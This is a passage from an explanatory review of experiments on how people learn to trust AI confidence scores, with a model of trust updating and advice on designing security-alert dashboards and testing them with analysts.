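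The researchers then varied the number of confident mistakes. In the next table, the bets and judgments come from after question 40, at least 20 questions after the bad spell ended. The winnings are counted from question 19.

| Confident mistakes | Average bet | Judged correctly | Winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8¢ | 92% | 207¢ |
| 1 | 6.4¢ | 88% | 188¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 82% | 193¢ |
| 5 | 5.3¢ | 90% | 158¢ |
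| 7 | 5.5¢ | 86% | 147¢ |
| 9 | 5.8¢ | 84% | 118¢ |

The figures vary a lot, as one would expect with small groups (the three main ones had 30 people each). By the end, people who had seen five mistakes were almost as good at judging the AI as people who had seen none, but they bet less. The payment rule rewarded large bets, since anyone more likely to be right than wrong earns most on average by betting the full ten cents. Based on the averages in the table, smaller bets account for more than four-fifths of what this group was losing per question by then.

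Slow recovery may be partly a sensible response to a poor record. A participant who tallied answers with scores of 70% or more would see about three in the first ten questions, all correct, then five wrong ones during the bad spell and about 12 correct ones in the last 45 questions. By the end, about 15 of 20 would have been correct, or roughly 75%, while someone who had no bad spell would never have seen such an answer fail. The participant also couldn't know that the bad spell was over. Still, even 75% would justify a full bet.

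Confident errors in one subject also lowered trust in the other, though by less. When the errors were all in mathematics or all in trivia, bets fell by 0.94 cents on that kind of question and by 0.53 cents on the other.

### Learning what the score means

In the betting game, people had learned to use an unexplained score within a few dozen questions. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people could do the same when the score was wrong from the start. Each of their 200 participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, saw which colour the AI picked as more common and its confidence score, and then judged whether the AI was right. The colours were equally common, so watching the dots didn't help. Participants could learn only by comparing the scores with the feedback after each of the 50 rounds, which showed whether the AI had been right.

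The AI was right half the time in every group. With standard scores, right answers mostly came with scores above 50% and wrong answers with scores below it. The overconfident AI had higher scores for both, so the best cut-off for trusting its answers was about 75%, compared with about 25% for the underconfident AI. In one group the scores were reversed, so a low score meant the AI was probably right.

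| Share of rounds judged correctly | Rounds 1–10 | Rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard scores | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people shown overconfident or underconfident scores did as well as people shown standard ones. Those with the overconfident AI believed 62% of its wrong answers at first, but only 19% in the last ten rounds. Reversed scores were much harder to correct for. In the last 20 rounds, 44% of people in that group were still right no more than 60% of the time, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

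### A model of how people learn

Li and Steyvers describe this learning with two quantities. Baseline trust, *b*, is how far someone leans towards believing the AI whatever its score. Sensitivity, *w*, is how strongly their belief follows the score. Together they turn the displayed confidence *c* into *v*, the person's own estimate of the chance that the AI is right:

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w \cdot \log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

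Someone with *b* = 0 and *w* = 1 takes the score at face value. A higher *b* makes them believe the AI more at every score. If *w* is zero, they ignore the score, and if *w* is negative, they believe the AI less when its confidence is higher.

After each round, the person compares their estimate with the outcome *g*, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The difference, *g* − *v*, is the surprise, and both quantities move in proportion to it:

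$$b_{\text{new}} = b + \alpha_b (g - v)$$

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \alpha_w (g - v) \cdot \log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The learning rates *α* set how big each step is, and they differ for right and wrong answers.

Take a typical beginner, with *b* = 0.60 and *w* = 0.69, who sees the overconfident AI give an answer with a score of 90%. The log odds of 90% are 2.20, so the right-hand side of the first equation is 0.60 + 0.69 × 2.20 = 2.12, and *v* is about 89%. The answer turns out to be wrong, so the surprise is −0.89. In this group, the average learning rates after a wrong answer were 0.46 for baseline trust and 0.05 for sensitivity:

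$$b_{\text{new}} = 0.60 - 0.46 \times 0.89 \approx 0.19$$

$$w_{\text{new}} = 0.69 - 0.05 \times 0.89 \times 2.20 \approx 0.59$$

The next time the beginner sees a score of 90%, they will estimate about an 82% chance that the AI is right. Their estimate for a score of 50% has also fallen, from 65% to 55%, even though the mistake didn't involve that score. This is because the mistake mostly lowered their baseline trust, which applies to every answer. In the city experiments, doubts about the scores may similarly have led people to doubt the AI.

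If the AI's next answer also has a score of 90% and is right, this mainly raises sensitivity, because the learning rates after a right answer were 0.55 for sensitivity and 0.29 for baseline trust. The person's estimate of the AI's chance of being right returns to about 88% for a score of 90%, but rises only to 56% for a score of 50%. After many rounds like these, people believe high scores and dismiss middling ones. By round 50, baseline trust in this group had fallen to −1.9 and sensitivity had risen to about 2.8. Someone with those values would take a score of 90% to mean a 99% chance of being right, 70% to mean 62%, and 50% to mean 13%.

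According to the model, people who learned that the scores were reversed ended with an average sensitivity of −2.15, meaning they took low scores as a sign of right answers. The others ended at 0.01. They had stopped believing that high scores meant right answers but had not learned that low scores did, so they treated the scores as uninformative.

These learning rates were estimated by fitting the model to people's choices, and the model correctly predicted 75% of those choices. The model describes the learning well, but other processes could produce similar curves.

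### Why did people adapt in one experiment and stay wary in another?

The dot experiment suggests that people adapt quickly to bad scores, while the betting game suggests that a few bad scores do lasting damage. The findings conflict partly because the researchers measured different things. In the dot experiment they counted correct judgments, which also mostly recovered in the betting game after five confident mistakes. Bets did not recover, but the dot experiment didn't involve betting.

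| | City photographs, with warning | Betting game | Dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | On 10 practice photographs, then none | After each of 60 answers | After each of 50 answers |
| Fault in the scores | Ten points off on average, throughout | A short bad spell | Large and steady |
| Stakes | Not comparable | Up to 10¢ won or lost per answer | 1¢ for each right judgment |
| Own opinion about the answer | Yes | No | No |

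Feedback can explain why people shown the city photographs did worse than people shown the dots, but not why the betting game turned out differently, since its participants also got feedback every time. The number of consistent examples better explains the betting game result. The pattern stayed the same through all 50 rounds of the dot experiment, while participants in the betting game learned one pattern, saw it fail five times, and then had to decide whether it had returned.

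The stakes probably mattered too. Participants missed out on one cent when they misjudged the dots, but a confident mistake in the betting game could cost them ten cents they already had. People who dislike losses more than they like equal gains would bet less after such a loss, even if they knew the AI was usually right. No experiment has varied the stakes and the pattern of errors separately, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

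The dot experiment also made learning unusually easy. Its scores separated right answers from wrong ones so well that an ideal observer could have judged 97% of the answers correctly. The language models' scores in Sun and colleagues' experiment were far less informative, so users of those models would learn much less from each outcome. These users would also have their own opinions about the answers, which could help them catch errors but would give them one more thing to weigh against the score.

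### How often do real users find out whether the AI was right?

Outside experiments, people rarely learn after every answer whether it was right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) notes that the outcome of financial, dietary or career advice may come too late to learn from, and that some historical, personal and political questions never get a settled answer. Users may pick up other clues, such as an AI contradicting itself or making a mistake about something they know well, but these don't show how often an answer with a score of 80% is right.

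*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) points out that many widely used AI applications quickly show users signs of whether an answer was correct. A programmer whose code won't run knows at once that something is wrong, although code that does run may still contain errors. Participants in Zhang and colleagues' income task, who made good use of high scores, also got feedback after every case.

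Many professionals get feedback on only some of their decisions, often the failures. In *Pneumonia diagnosis performance in the emergency department*, which is about diagnosis in general rather than AI, one clinician said they often hear nothing about a patient unless the patient returns or is hospitalized. Suppose such a clinician used an AI that labeled 100 patients "no pneumonia, 90%" and was right about 90 of them. If six of the ten misdiagnosed patients returned, the clinician would hear about six errors and no successes. In Li and Steyvers' model, each of those six updates would lower baseline trust, even though the score was accurate.

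Even regular feedback doesn't always change what people say they believe. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people each had 30 rounds with an AI, on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each round, they learned whether the AI had been right and estimated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of rounds, the estimate didn't move. People were more likely to change it when the outcome was further from what they had expected, and their changes were on average close to the size Bayes' rule implies. Some of the unchanged estimates may hide small shifts that people didn't bother to report. Participants were also estimating the AI's overall accuracy, which is easier to track than its accuracy at each level of a confidence score.

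## What should dashboards and interfaces show?

A dashboard should show a confidence score only if the score could change what the user does. Next to the score, it should show how often predictions with similar scores have been right, along with something the user can check. No experiment has tested this combination, so the advice rests partly on judgment. The closest test comes from computer security, where analysts sort through automated alerts.

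### Security alerts on four displays

Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, had 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students each sort 16 simulated alerts into real threats, harmless anomalies and false positives. An AI recommended an answer for each alert. Each person saw four alerts on each of four displays. One showed the AI's confidence as bars and shading, and another gave a written rationale of two or three sentences. A third showed what would have changed the recommendation (counterfactuals), with sliders for trying out changes. The last showed a confidence bar, with a written rationale that people could choose to open.

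| | Confidence | Written rationale | Counterfactuals | Confidence and optional rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Seconds per alert | 18.4 | 16.7 | 21.2 | 19.1 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Trust questionnaire (0 to 100) | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |
| Changed their first judgment | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

People were least accurate with confidence alone. Adding the optional rationale raised accuracy by 17 points (*p* < .001) and time per alert by only 0.7 seconds. But nobody saw the recommendation by itself, so the experiment can't show whether confidence alone was worse than showing no confidence at all. Hovering over the confidence display also showed how the confidence would shift if the data were different, so the display wasn't quite score-only.

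The statistics also look too strong for the amount of data. Each person judged four alerts per display, so their accuracy on each display could vary only in steps of 25 percentage points. If luck were the only source of variation within displays, the averages in the table would give an *F* statistic of about 3, which is barely significant, but the paper reports 18.42. Luck would matter less if some alerts were very easy and others very hard, but the gap between the two values is large.

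Rajhans doesn't report how often the AI was right, or separate its right recommendations from its wrong ones. People may have become more accurate by following a good AI more often. The paper calls the questionnaire result "trust calibration", but a higher score only means more trust, whether or not the AI was reliable. The last row counts every change of mind, including changes from right to wrong. Rajhans is a senior manager at Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software, so independent replication would be valuable.

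### Marking doubt inside a long answer

A security alert gives one verdict, but a language model's reply may contain a dozen claims, and a single score doesn't show which are doubtful. Villavicencio and colleagues tested two more detailed displays in their experiment with medical questions. One was a diagram of the arguments for and against the model's answer, with an uncertainty score for each. The other shaded individual words in red, using darker shades for words the model had given a lower probability.

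| | No score | Scores for each argument | Shaded words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with right answers | 82.7% | 82.0% | 88.6% |
| Agreement with wrong answers | 51.7% | 51.9% | 57.3% |
| Final accuracy | 65.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |

Neither the shaded words nor the diagram improved accuracy. People who saw shaded words agreed with the model significantly more often overall, by almost the same amount whether it was right or wrong. The diagram didn't change agreement, but it made people check less. They opened links on 32% of questions and searched the web on 25%, compared with 56% and 34% without a score. The researchers suggest that people treated the diagram as a substitute for outside checking.

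The displays differed in more than their level of detail. The diagram used the model's stated confidence and included counterarguments, while the shading used word probabilities. So the experiment can't show that finer detail by itself caused either effect.

Marking some passages as uncertain may also make the rest look safe. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring the uncertainty of individual passages, warns that readers may assume someone has checked the unmarked text. This assumption is most dangerous when a model repeats the same false claim every time, because consistency-based scores miss such errors.

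In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a display that also showed people what to check. Their 18 participants each reviewed two long answers from a language model before passing them to an imagined teammate, and were allowed five checks per answer. In one answer, each sentence was labeled as having low, medium or high support. For the other, the U-Lens display picked out and ranked doubtful details, showed what might be wrong with them and suggested how to check.

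| | Support labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Checks spent on text without errors (of 5) | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Checked items judged correctly | 62.5% | 72.5% (not significant) |
| Mental demand (1 to 7) | 5.56 | 3.94 |

Pointing people to specific doubts saved time and effort, but it's less clear that it improved their judgment. Eight participants found the explanations too long or repetitive. Some said they stopped reading unmarked text carefully, and one said they would never verify an unmarked sentence. People could therefore save time but miss errors the software didn't mark.

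### Explanations that appear only when needed

Interfaces can also save users' attention by showing an explanation only when it is likely to help. In the experiments in *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), laypeople answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients from their symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants answered alone, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their own answer. They also learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

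Doctors' trust ratings predicted their mistakes on the next problem. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% when it was higher.

The researchers then varied the explanation according to the person's trust. When people rated their trust below 5, they saw reasons for the AI's answer, and when they rated it above 8, they saw reasons against it. In a test with LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small language model from 2024, this reduced under-reliance at low trust from 65.1% to 44.4%, and over-reliance at high trust from 56.4% to 42.4%. The percentages cover only problems on which the person and the AI initially disagreed. In other experiments, always showing explanations helped less, and always showing reasons for the AI's answer made doctors less accurate.

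Interfaces could add a pause when users' trust is high, since making people wait ten seconds before answering in that situation reduced over-reliance. A false ten-second message that the AI was "thinking", shown when trust was low, didn't help.

These results probably overstate how well the method would work in a product. The figures cover only moments of low or high trust, and the explanations affect who reaches those moments. If an explanation restores someone's trust, their later decisions drop out of the low-trust group, so the people left may differ from those in the comparison group. In the experiments that tested reasons for the AI's answer, people had to wait 15 seconds whenever they saw an explanation, and the wait itself may have helped.

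A real dashboard would have to ask users how much they trust the AI after every decision, because the researchers couldn't estimate trust well from behaviour. It would also need to find out whether each decision was right. It may also be dishonest to show the case for an answer to people who distrust the AI and the case against it to people who trust the AI. Srinivasan and Thomason say designers should tell users when a system is modelling their trust.

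The AI's own confidence would be an easier trigger, since the software already has it. Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, studied the effect of explanations when an AI is wrong and reports low confidence. They reanalysed data from 242 people who judged loan or job applications. Everyone saw the AI's confidence, along with either how much each fact about the applicant contributed to the AI's output or a more general summary of the model's rules.

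Among people who did not much enjoy effortful thinking, those who saw the contributions copied 11% of these wrong answers, while those who saw the rules copied 28%. Among people who did enjoy it, the figures were 24% for the contributions and 17% for the rules. The researchers suggest that people who enjoy effortful thinking may use the details to convince themselves that the AI's answer is right.

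This is too little evidence to justify tailoring displays to personality. It comes from 133 decisions, the interaction was only just significant (*p* = .041), and nobody saw the score without an explanation. The reported figures also don't clearly agree. The printed regression implies about 81% copying in its baseline group, which comes from the hiring task, while the text gives about 28% for both tasks combined. The original loan study, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), had 288 participants and found no significant difference in reliance between people who enjoy effortful thinking more and those who enjoy it less.

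### How does Google's advice compare?

Google PAIR's *Explainability + Trust*, a chapter of its People + AI Guidebook, recommends testing whether showing confidence helps before deciding how to show it, and considering leaving it out if it wouldn't affect the user's decision or might mislead. The chapter gives 85.8% versus 87% as an example of a difference that users may not know how to act on. It also describes percentages as risky because beginners may not know whether 80% is high, and suggests alternatives such as categories or a short list of likely answers.

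Most of this fits the experiments. According to the chapter, each category should also come with a clear action. The labels in Tatasciore's vehicle experiment did not include one, and students became warier of "somewhat" confident advice even though following it was still their best option.

The evidence gives less support to the chapter's advice that designers should never give the "what" without the "why" when stakes are high. Medical students and people judging skin lesions followed more wrong AI advice when it came with reasons they couldn't check. Such reasons are more dangerous when stakes are high, so the chapter's advice should apply only when users can check the reasons they see.

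In the chapter, Google PAIR also suggests that user researchers ask people how much they trust a recommendation and how satisfied they are with its explanation, but neither answer shows whether people reject the AI's mistakes. Google PAIR draws partly on unpublished company research, so outsiders can't judge how well its advice is supported.

### Redesigning one alert

In an invented example, an employee's laptop sends four gigabytes of data to an unfamiliar address at two in the morning, and a security analyst's dashboard shows "Threat, 87%". The analyst can close the alert or escalate it for investigation.

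The first problem is that 87% could describe the chance of an attack, its severity or the share of warning signs present. The new display labels the number "Estimated chance that this is a real attack". The choice of label is mostly a judgment, because researchers have shown that people read percentages in conflicting ways but have hardly tested whether clearer wording improves decisions. The display doesn't explain why the score is 87% and not 70%. Sun reports that in the fact-checking experiment with Qwen, that kind of explanation didn't significantly change how people used the AI's verdicts or how much they said they relied on the AI.

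Next, the team checks how often such alerts have been right. Of 400 past alerts with scores between 80% and 90%, 248, or 62%, were real attacks. With this many alerts, the margin of error is about five points, so the score is clearly too high. A warning would leave the analyst to correct the score, which people did badly in the experiment with city photographs. The team therefore corrects it first, and the display now shows 62% with the count beneath it.

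Some evidence supports showing the count. In an experiment summarised in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), Rechkemmer and Yin found that an AI's observed accuracy had more effect than its stated confidence on whether people accepted its answers. But reading about a track record isn't the same as observing it, and in the income task, showing accuracy on similar cases worked no better than showing a score. The count also has to be accurate. If investigators look only at escalated alerts, they will miss attacks whose alerts analysts closed by mistake, so they should also examine a random sample of closed alerts.

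The display should then name any important information that the model didn't use, such as a list of the company's approved backup servers that it couldn't access. Rajhans and Google PAIR both recommend disclosing such gaps. Google's example is a running app that warns users that its evening routes don't take street lights into account. The experimental results are mixed. Knowing what the model hadn't used helped people forecasting demand but didn't stop the radiologists from double-counting.

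The last addition is something to check. To choose a useful check, the team has to know how low the chance of an attack must be before the analyst can close the alert. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, use a standard formula for this:

$$t = \frac{C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{false alarm}} + C_{\text{missed attack}}}$$

If a missed attack does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, the analyst should escalate when the chance of an attack is above 1/11, or about 9%. At 62%, the analyst should escalate unless a check can bring the chance below 9%.

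One possible check is whether the laptop had a backup scheduled that night. Suppose this is true of 30% of false alarms like this one and 2% of attacks. If the analyst finds a scheduled backup, the odds of an attack become

$$\frac{62}{38} \times \frac{2}{30} \approx 0.11$$

The chance of an attack is then about 10%, so the analyst should still escalate, and the check hasn't helped. A better check is whether the data went to an approved backup server. If it did in 30% of false alarms but only 0.1% of attacks, a match lowers the chance of an attack to about 0.5%, and the analyst can close the alert. This works only because the model hadn't already used the list of approved servers.

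The finished display has four short lines:

| Purpose | Text on the screen | Support |
|---|---|---|
| What the figure refers to | "Estimated chance that this is a real attack: 62%" | Mostly judgment |
| How often such alerts were right | "248 of the last 400 similar alerts were attacks" | Some evidence, but no advantage over a score |
| What the model left out | "Not used: list of approved backup servers" | Mixed evidence |
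| What to check | "Is the address on that list? If not, escalate" | Mei and colleagues found savings in time and effort, but no significant gain in accuracy |

The fourth line also has some support from *AI, Take the Wheel*, where explanations that cited evidence people could check led to better switching. Only a simulation supports the cost threshold behind that line. With one of the two models that Chowdhury and Tanvir tried, calibrated scores and a 9% threshold cut missed attacks from 23,693 to 2,286 and raised false alarms from 12,959 to 20,396. But no people took part, and the simulation assumed that analysts would always obey the threshold, so it doesn't show how they would respond to the display.

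### Time, attention and when to leave the number out

Suppose an analyst handles 300 alerts in a shift. At the speeds in Rajhans, the optional rationale would add about three and a half minutes to the shift compared with confidence alone, and counterfactuals would add 14 minutes. Checking every alert would take far longer, over 13 hours at the average of 2.65 minutes per check for participants using U-Lens. The dashboard should therefore suggest a check only when the result could change the decision. If that applied to 30 alerts, the checks would take about 80 minutes.

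The interface can hide everything else until the user clicks to see it. Analysts in Rajhans's experiment liked being able to open more detail when they needed it. People may never open it, though, and 42% of participants said they glanced at the confidence display but rarely inspected its details.

Dashboards should sometimes leave out the confidence score. If a dashboard shows only alerts with at least a 50% chance of being an attack, and analysts should escalate everything above 9%, they should escalate every alert shown, whatever its exact score. The score can still help decide which alert to investigate first, but the software can sort the queue by score without displaying it.

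A team should also leave the score out if it hasn't checked the model's calibration, or if wrong answers get scores as high as right ones, as often happened with ChatGPT-5 on the LSAT questions. If the scores are informative but users still overrule the AI at the wrong times, selective automation may work better than any display. Where no score appears, a note such as "Reliability not yet measured" would at least discourage users from inferring confidence from the AI's speed or fluency. Recommending this note is also a judgment, and the note's effect needs testing.

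### A test that a product team could run

The basic design is an experiment with three displays and alerts whose correct answers the team already knows:

1. Choose 80 past alerts that the model didn't learn from, including 20 that it got wrong if it is usually right 75% of the time. Some of the errors should be attacks that it called harmless.
2. Randomly assign people who do this work to an opaque display, a score-only display or the explained display. Every group should judge the same alerts in a random order.
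3. Use the same corrected score on both displays that have one. Otherwise, the test can't separate the benefit of explaining the score from the benefit of correcting it.
4. Match the time pressure of the real job, and give feedback during the test only if users normally get it.
5. Record each decision and how long it took. Report agreement with correct advice and error recovery separately, and only then overall accuracy.

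At about 19 seconds per alert, the test would take roughly 25 minutes. A fourth group working without AI would show how well people do on their own, so there would be no need to ask everyone for an initial answer.

An experiment on used-car prices shows why the team needs both measures of reliance. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged prices with an AI that was right 75% of the time. One group saw only the AI's overall answer. Another also saw its separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications, with a written explanation of each.

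| | Overall answer | Separate assessments and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with correct advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Error recovery | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Final accuracy | 61.8% | 66.9% |

Accuracy was higher with the fuller display, but people were mostly just following the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Per 100 cars, they accepted about seven more right answers and caught about two fewer errors. The fuller display would do more harm than good if missing one of the AI's errors were more than about 3.4 times as harmful as rejecting a right answer.

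The same experiment suggests that displaying agreement between different parts of an AI can lead people to miss more errors. People caught 25.0% of errors when they could see that the photo and specification assessments agreed, compared with 37.5% when they couldn't. The AI was right equally often whether or not the two agreed, so people were treating agreement as evidence of accuracy when it wasn't. A security dashboard that shows "three detectors agree" could have the same effect if the detectors share data or make the same mistakes.

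The test also needs enough people. For a standard comparison between two groups, the number needed in each is roughly

$$n = 2\left(\frac{2.8 \times SD}{d}\right)^2$$

where *SD* is how much individuals' results vary and *d* is the smallest difference worth detecting. The factor 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level. Accuracy in the car experiment had a standard deviation of 11.5 points, so its groups of 60 could reliably detect a difference of about six points. To detect three points, each group would need about 230 people.

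Error recovery is harder to measure because it depends only on the cases the AI gets wrong. Each person in the car experiment saw four such cases. With a recovery rate of 40%, chance alone would give individual rates a standard deviation of about 24 points, and detecting a ten-point difference would take about 94 people per group. If each person saw 20 wrong alerts, 19 people per group would be enough to account for chance, though real differences between people would raise that number.

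Few security teams have that many analysts. A small team can have everyone use all three displays, with different alerts on each, and rotate which alerts appear on which display. Chowdhury and Tanvir plan a similar test with 40 people, but they would show each person the same alerts on every display. They propose shuffling the alerts, but that won't stop people from remembering some of their earlier answers.

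Before the test, the team should also decide how to weigh the two kinds of AI error. When an analyst agrees with a wrong label, an attack labeled harmless goes through, and a backup labeled an attack leads to a needless investigation. If the team counts a missed attack as ten times as bad as a false alarm, a display that helps analysts catch one more attack that the AI missed is worth using even if it adds nine false alarms and lowers their overall accuracy.
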